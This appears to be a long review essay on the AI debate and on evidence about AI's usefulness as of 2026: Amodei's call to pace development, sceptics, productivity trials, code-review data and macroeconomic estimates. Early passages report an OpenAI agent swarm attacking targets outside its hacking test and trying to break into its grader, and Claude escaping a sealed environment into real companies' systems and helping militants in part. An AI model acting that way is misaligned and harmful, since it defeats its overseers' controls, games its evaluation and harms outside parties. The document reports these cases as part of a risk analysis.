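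Amodei is both hopeful and fearful about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning of "real danger" from superhuman AI. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but he now wanted the industry to slow down.

Amodei thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, had begun to drive much faster progress since about the summer. During a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets outside their task, including Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. The incident also bears on MIRI's argument about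 obstacles, since a grader is an obstacle to an agent pursuing a high score. However, people noticed the attack and could learn from it, and MIRI expects such second chances to run out.

His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

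The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found some readers who took the essay for a marketing ploy and others who thought it did far too little. It is reasonable to suspect marketing, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But a marketing motive would not make the warning false, and outside evaluators could embarrass the company that lets them in.

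In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), one of the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, objected in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

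Much of this dispute is about how long it takes to learn to control a superintelligent system. A country with a two-year lead could slow down alone if two years are enough, but it would need its rivals to slow down too if the work takes ten. Someone who expects a long plateau thinks everyone will get those years without a treaty.

### The dismissers

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna deny much of the value that all these people take for granted. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for very different technologies, and that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. They regard promises of paradise and warnings of extinction as two versions of the same sales pitch.

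Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier made the point about understanding with a story. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It does well with small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has only ever encountered words.

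This was a good argument about systems that learned only from text. Developers now also train models on whether their programs run, which is rather like letting the octopus see whether its advice about the bear works. In any case, the programmer at the insurance firm does not need to settle what understanding is to benefit when the model's test code catches a bug.

Bender and Hanna are more convincing about work. They expect AI to make jobs worse more often than it replaces them. A translator's agency, for example, might start sending her machine drafts to correct at half her old rate. The drafts may be good enough to save the agency money and still leave her with duller work and less pay. That complaint applies even if the tool is useful, and it would still apply if the tool became much better.

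In *AI Is Slowing Down*, the writer Ed Zitron (2026) attacks the industry's finances and says that people excited about generative AI are either victims or perpetrators of a con. He argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He puts the planned data centres at 190 gigawatts and uses a figure from Nvidia's chief executive of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. He gives the total cost as $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but those inputs multiply to between $15.2 trillion and $19 trillion. The mistake understates his case, although companies may never build much of what they have planned.

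If Zitron is right about the finances, many investors will lose money, but that would not show that the models are useless. Investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost fortunes, but passengers kept using the trains. A financial collapse would slow progress by cutting off the money for larger models, so Zitron's evidence is more relevant to how far AI will advance than to what it can do now.

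### Little use now, enormous gains later

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever and Karpathy, described himself in the subtitle of a December 2025 essay as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

His reason is that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Earlier that year Patel (2025) reported spending perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and drafting essays with him. He rated them five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but after six months she would know what he likes and what his audience enjoys. A model can pick up some of his preferences during a session but loses them by the next one. He says written instructions don't solve this, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student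 away at the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

Two Anthropic researchers told Patel that white-collar work could be automated within about five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could collect training data for each task. Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was judging the models of mid-2025, and coding agents in particular have improved a lot since then, but his point about learning does not depend on how good a model is when it starts a job.

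It also puts him at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for what the models cannot do. He argues that firms hire people all the time and that an AI able to do a person's job would be easier to hire than a person, since it could read all the company's files in minutes. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. That is true of many programmers, but foreign doctors who can already practise medicine often spend years getting a licence. Patel's argument therefore works better for lightly regulated office jobs than for hospital jobs.

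He also argues that the companies wouldn't pay for special training in web browsers and spreadsheets if their models were about to learn such things on the job. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company that expected a breakthrough in three years would still want to sell a model with spreadsheet skills next year.

Patel's long-term forecast is dramatic. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032. After that, copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He expected this ability to learn to arrive gradually, and in December he thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years after a first crude version.

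Some of his readers thought his timeline was too long. An *AI 2027* co-author put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, expecting AI to be speeding up the research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. If Greenblatt is right, continual learning may arrive through many small improvements, and scaling could supply some of them.

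Patel is almost the reverse of the programmer at the insurance firm. She gets a lot from today's model and expects little more, while he got little from it and expects an enormous amount. Here is how the main views compare:

| View | Useful now? | Will scaling continue to work? | Transformation soon? | Grave danger? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value present AI, doubt scaling | Yes | Only up to a point | Unlikely through scaling alone | They disagree | Use what works and look for new methods |
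| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but careful choices can make it very small | Slow down without stopping |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Perhaps, though other methods may work too | Quite possibly | Yes, extinction is the default | Have governments halt development |
| Bender and Hanna, Zitron | Much less than claimed | No | No | Mostly harm done by the industry | Resist the hype |
| Patel | Somewhat | Not far enough without continual learning | Possible, but more likely in a decade or two | A real possibility | Prepare even for an early arrival |

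### Doubt about scaling and worry about risk

People who doubt scaling disagree about danger because their doubt is about future models, and some of the danger comes from existing ones. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that simply scaling language models won't be nearly enough. He still wants someone to intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears "cyber mayhem", not extinction, and compares the test behind the Hugging Face attack to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest.

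Newport is less convincing when he dismisses self-improvement as an idea that futurists have been selling since the 1960s, because an old idea can still come true. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which thought AI was probably behind most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But Newport's case for intervention does not depend on his being right about superintelligence, since the attack has already happened.

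Misuse has happened too. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* cites a Washington Post report on militants in northern Yemen who asked Claude for programming help while trying to build guided rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of their requests but answered some. The militants did not succeed in building the weapons, so the case shows that safeguards help but don't block everything. Separately, during a security test, Claude escaped an environment that should have been sealed and reached the systems of three real companies.

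Such risks can grow even if the models stay the same. Suppose an agent does something seriously unauthorised once in every 100,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, there will be about ten incidents a day, and if they give it 100 million, about a thousand. A plateau would still limit how much harm any one incident could do, and it would give security teams time to fix weaknesses before attackers got better tools. A doubter therefore has reason to worry less about extinction in the next few years, but not much less about hacking.

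Fear of catastrophe does not depend on scaling alone. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear that language models can reach superintelligence. They discuss these models because that approach is currently working, but their warning applies to superintelligence whoever builds it and however they do it. Researchers are already looking for other routes, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the money behind them. If LeCun's world models succeed where language models fail, he will have been right about scaling, but MIRI will still have the same worry about his systems.

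Doubt about scaling can even make the danger harder to see coming. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that will look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes dangerous. He guesses that going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might take 30 person-years of research or less, whereas *AI 2027* imagines millions. He admits that his guess is unusual, and nothing in the history of language models supports it. If he were right, though, a small team could do the work in a few years, and inspectors at the largest AI companies would probably be looking in the wrong place.

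## How much present systems help in controlled tests of work

Dwarkesh Patel rated the models he tried on his podcast five out of ten, while the programmer at the insurance firm would complain loudly if she lost hers. Neither has measured how much the models help, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Researchers can get better evidence by randomly choosing which jobs someone does with AI, or by giving the same job to a model and a professional and asking experts to compare the results.

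### The first trials

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang set short writing tasks for 453 professionals and gave ChatGPT to a randomly chosen half. That half took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Newer and weaker agents gained the most, and the best ones gained little. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they mainly show how much even weak models could help people who write short texts.

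AI also sped up programmers in early trials. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two that found speedups of 56 and 21 percent. In the first, participants wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. A model's training text probably includes many such servers, and the task requires no knowledge of an existing program. Most paid programming instead involves changing a large, old program without breaking it.

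### METR's trial with experienced programmers

To test AI on that kind of work, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source programs. On average, the developers had worked on their program for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each job. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed.

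Listing the jobs before the coin flip matters because it fixed them, so only the time could change. If researchers had instead counted finished jobs, a developer with AI could have looked more productive by splitting one job into three.

Jobs took 19 percent longer with AI. The table shows what this means for a job that takes 100 minutes by hand, next to what people had expected:

| | Minutes with AI |
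|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers could predict fairly well which jobs would take long, but they misjudged how AI affected completion times, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. These include the size of the programs and the developers' familiarity with them, since people who have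 worked on a program for years often know where a bug is before they finish describing it to a model.

The coin flip makes this good evidence that AI caused the delay. But the trial covered only 16 people, and the plausible range runs from 2 to 39 percent slower. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new or unfamiliar programs, where AI may well have saved time even with the tools of the time. Those tools also date from the first half of 2025. The trial's finding about self-reports has probably aged better, since it concerns people more than software.

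### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, submitting more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both ranges include no effect.

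The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the study. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the result. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves her one hour on eight of them and eight hours on each of the other two:

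| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten jobs | 100 | 76 | 24% |
| The eight jobs she submits | 80 | 72 | 10% |

The coin flip is fair for the eight jobs she submits, but the trial measures less than half of what AI does for her.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people for reasons unrelated to AI. Timing the work became harder too, because if an agent spends an hour on one job while its user works on another, nobody can say exactly how long the user spent on the first.

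An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives some idea of how much the missing jobs matter. It estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on jobs that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. Their expectations therefore had some predictive value, and the jobs they held back were probably ones where AI helps most. But 12 percent is still a small gain for jobs that they expected AI to speed up a lot.

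METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but the fuller account, which is the better guide, calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any gain. AI probably now speeds up the kind of developer it slowed down in early 2025, but nobody knows by how much.

People who turn down paid work to keep using AI probably find it useful, but their refusals don't prove that it makes them much faster. They may be just as reluctant to give up a tool that makes work easier as one that saves time. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

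### Comparing models with professionals

Another kind of test leaves out the user and measures only the finished work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly at a computer, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the document or other product that an expert made in response. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

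For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the expert's product with a model's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6 percent of the time. Graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model, partly because Grok's work occasionally included its name. Two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time.

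*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out within weeks and seemed to contradict this. It uses 240 whole projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. They include animated advertisements, product designs, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average, though half took under 11.5, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

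The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. Evaluators found more than a third of the agents' submissions incomplete and nearly a fifth spoiled by corrupted files. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Anyone who still quotes that 2.5 percent is badly out of date:

| Date | Best model | Projects done as well as the freelancer |
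|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July figure, and Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports the November leaderboard. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent, so only the top model has made the latest jump so far.

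Part of the rise comes from a better setup rather than from the models themselves. By July, the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. This is a fair measure of present capability, since customers can set up agents this way too.

The success rate is also a poor measure of savings. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A hundred attempts would cost at most $15,000 and produce about 16 acceptable results, at up to $950 each. The same projects cost $633 on average when a person did them. At a success rate of 41 percent, the maximum cost per acceptable result would be about $360. Most attempts stop short of the limit, so the true costs are lower, but the client must also work out which results are acceptable.

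#### Why the two tests disagreed

Both tests ask whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's, so a stricter standard does not explain the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 percent. Task length is not the main reason either, since the Center for AI Safety found that a model's chance of success on the index does not fall as the human working time rises. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

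The kind of work explains more of the difference. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while the index includes a lot of video, sound and 3D design, where several files must fit together. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model of the room was malformed, which a client would have noticed immediately on asking to see the bath from another angle.

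Models also have trouble noticing such faults. An automated judge built for the index and adjusted to match human verdicts on older models passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. Checking the bathroom requires opening the 3D file and looking around inside it, a skill the agent lacked when it did the job.

GDPval's tasks also include everything the model needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real life, and the models they tested did worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's briefs are fairly complete too. They expect progress on both tests to accompany real usefulness, but they don't think a high score would mean AI can do a whole profession's work.

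Two more recent tests of office work show how much results depend on such choices. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, law and consulting, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, on which nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In its finance task, the model works on an imaginary company takeover and must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. To judge how much AI would help, a bank should check which test is more like its own work, and then try the models on some of that work.

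Scores also depend heavily on whether partial credit is given. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models including newer ones, none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both results can hold for the same piece of work. For example, a report with nine sound sections and one wrong chart earns most of the points but can't be published as it stands.

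The Remote Labor Index is better at testing whether AI can replace workers than whether it can help them. A designer who receives a flawed ring model from an AI might correct it in an hour and save herself a day, but the index records that project as a failure. A large part of an accountant's job is finding out from the client what the numbers mean, so GDPval's high scores can mislead readers into thinking that a machine could do half of the job.

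### Where the gain goes between code and product

Programmers keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can study AI's help beyond a single task. Most teams submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added to the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

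The company hit the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, which is 2.09 times as many. But other things had also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with AI to the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not started yet, give about 1.14 and 1.18, and the 1.18 estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. That is plausible, but the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

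Developers told to double their number of pull requests might game the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of new features and bug fixes also rose. This is decent evidence against gaming but weaker evidence that developers did more work, because AI can write more code than necessary. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour a job was expected to take, yet they worked more slowly.

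Adopting AI was associated with a 44 percent rise in output in codebases started since 2022, but only a 12 percent rise in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. This fits what METR found in early 2025 and suggests that large old programs remained difficult for AI even after the models had become much better. The newer codebases also used more modern programming languages, which may partly explain the difference.

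The extra code then had to pass review, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented on fewer pull requests and more often simply approved them.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality, since developers had to undo changes no more often than before. But undoing a change is drastic, and many defects never lead to it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports less comforting data from Faros, an analytics company that tracks 22,000 developers. In those data, individual output stayed higher with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains.

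The evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people typically review pull requests with traces of AI about 8 percentage points less often than those without. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific people. Review was least common for developers the study calls fleet operators. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024, when the study found no traces of AI, and less than 30 percent later.

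*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the gain further, through to software that people can install. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers over the same period. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40 percent. The total increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

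Demirer and colleagues found that the 180 percent increase in commits came with only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases, so most of the extra work never reached users. A developer who used to save 100 changes and release ten versions would now save 280 changes and release 13 versions. Four large app stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise. Total use could stay flat even if the new apps were good, because people have limited time for their phones and a good new app may replace a worse one.

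Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that software development is only as fast as its slowest step. Someone must still decide what to build, test it with customers and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This measures how well one input can replace another, and a value near zero means hardly at all.

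A standard formula shows how restrictive that is. Let A stand for the amount of AI work and H for the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and suppose for illustration that they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³) raised to the power −⅓:

| AI work | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
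| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Doubling the AI work raises output by about a fifth, and after that even unlimited AI work adds almost nothing more unless the human steps also speed up. The equal weights are made up, so the exact ceiling of 26 percent means little, but an elasticity this low always implies a ceiling. That ceiling can move if a company hands human steps to AI, as the one in He's study increasingly did with code review. Whether that helps depends on how many bugs the AI misses.

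The same difficulty arises inside AI companies, where the amount of code has grown even faster. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled how much a researcher there gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and the wordy code in METR's trial is a reason to doubt that.

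## What present systems are worth to firms and the economy, and would be worth if progress stopped

If coding agents have doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, other firms that buy them should eventually see similar gains in their accounts. Most firms report little gain so far, although AI sales are growing very fast.

### Rising sales and flat margins

OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a month later Sam Altman expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. Companies that rent out computing power have also grown quickly. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure 48 percent and Google Cloud 103 percent. Large corporate customers' spending on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, grew almost sevenfold.

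Customers wouldn't pay this much for these cloud services unless they expected AI to help them. But some of the biggest customers are AI developers, who pay partly with investors' money, so some of the revenue reflects hopes for AI more than any use a business has found for it.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Large firms adopt sooner, so those 18 percent employed 32 percent of workers. Because a firm that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks, the paper assumes that by mid-2026 people were using AI for only about a tenth of the work it suited.

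Large firms have begun to move from chatbots to agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Smaller firms stayed at 22 percent. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings was also unchanged, at 37 percent. The survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 12 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3 percent in manufacturing, so a company can count as scaling agents while most of its departments hardly use them.

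The 37 percent counts a firm that saves a thousand dollars the same as one that saves a hundred million, so it could stay flat while total savings grew. Also, few managers can know what their earnings would have been without AI. Still, if a year of much better models had brought obvious savings to many more companies, more managers would probably have noticed.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech* (2026). Revenue per worker was rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500 index. According to his figures in Fortune (2026), profit margins rose from around 15 to 25 percent at the seven between early 2023 and early 2026 but stayed around 10 percent at the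 rest.

Profit margins are a poor measure of AI's usefulness, because competition can pass the benefit on to customers. Suppose two rival insurers each use AI to cut the cost of a $100 policy from $90 to $88. If competition forces both to charge $98, they still earn $10 a policy, and customers save $2. Margins also move for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) notes that health-care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that started years before ChatGPT existed. Slok's figures are good evidence that shareholders outside technology have gained little from AI, but they don't rule out gains for others.

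Slok also says that mainstream companies are pulling back from AI spending, but PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that none of 180 technology executives at large American firms planned to cut the AI budget. Technology executives rarely ask for smaller technology budgets, though, and these executives answered between May and July, so their firms may have changed their plans by October.

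#### Danish pay records

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots suit, such as accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, which depend less on opinion than surveys of managers do. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but their pay and hours hardly changed. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

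Three percent of a 37-hour week is just over an hour. An accountant who saves it may answer more emails or recheck her figures while still working 37 hours for the same salary, so the records would not show any improvement in her work. They also end in 2024, before coding agents became common, so the study is better evidence of how slowly time savings affect pay than of how much time current models save.

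#### The 95 percent figure

MIT's much-quoted 95 percent failure figure for custom-built AI tools is weaker evidence than any of this. The researchers interviewed people at about 50 organisations and surveyed 153 managers. About 60 percent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had got one into successful use. The 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot, and one in four of those that ran one succeeded. Fortune still described the finding in July as only 5 percent of companies seeing a meaningful return on their pilots. General chatbots did better, with about 40 percent of organisations putting them into use.

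### Acemoglu's calculation

In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the costs it would save on that work, using these inputs:

- Language models and related software could substantially help with tasks that make up 19.9 percent of work.
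- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work.
- AI would save 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks. This is the midpoint between Noy and Zhang's 40 percent for writing and the 14 percent then reported for customer support.
- Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of those tasks, so the saving on the total cost is 14.4 percent.

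For every $1,000 the economy spends on production, AI would affect $46 and save 14.4 percent of that, or about $6.60, which is a gain of 0.66 percent. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the trials had used easy tasks with clear measures of success. When he assumed smaller savings on harder tasks, the gain fell to about 0.53 percent.

Critics mostly accept the multiplication but dispute the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose other published estimates and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the original estimate. The easiest input to dispute is the 23 percent, which comes from a study of computer vision. The study assessed, for example, whether a bakery that used cameras to check its ingredients would save enough to cover the cost of developing the system. A bakery that wants a chatbot to answer supplier emails can use an existing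 one, so it has no development cost to recover.

Other critics object to what Acemoglu leaves out, including new products and faster science. He doubted that science would contribute much within ten years, and he expected some new uses, such as manipulative advertising, to do harm. His view of science seems reasonable, since ten years is a short time for a new drug to get from the laboratory to patients. His view is weaker if AI is already speeding up AI development, as METR thinks it is at Anthropic.

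The economist Charles Jones expects modest effects even if AI becomes far more capable. He argues, in Conversable Economist's summary, that weak links in production hold back all the other steps. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free would have a limited benefit. In one of his calculations, which he calls illustrative, AI replaces all mental labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19 percent because the remaining inputs become the bottleneck.

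#### New inputs

Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, use much the same multiplication with newer figures and three scenarios for 2030. Anthropic's research institute published their paper, which is a reason to be wary of high estimates, but their lowest scenario comes out close to Acemoglu's result. The last column here is the product of the other four:

| | Tasks AI can help with | Share of that work done with AI | Gain on that work | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
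|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25% |
| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.2% |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 14% |

Korinek and colleagues measure gains in logarithms, so a gain they report as 30 percent means about 35 percent more output from the same work, and 80 percent means more than twice as much. Their full model gives almost the same productivity gains as this simple multiplication. The effects on GDP are larger, at 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent, because more productive firms also invest in more equipment.

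Each input in the extreme scenario is at most three times its value in the modest one, but the result is 20 times as large. Economists who disagree moderately about each input can therefore produce very different forecasts. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, according to Fortune (2026). Korinek and colleagues group this forecast with those resembling their substantial scenario, but 1.5 percent is much closer to their modest one.

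The mid-2026 row helps explain why Slok's charts show no effect. If a company spends $90 for every $100 of sales and AI cuts those costs by a quarter of a percent, it would save about 22 cents, and its margin would rise from 10 to 10.2 percent. A gain that small would be hidden by changes in wages, interest rates and other factors, so it would look the same as Slok's "zero".

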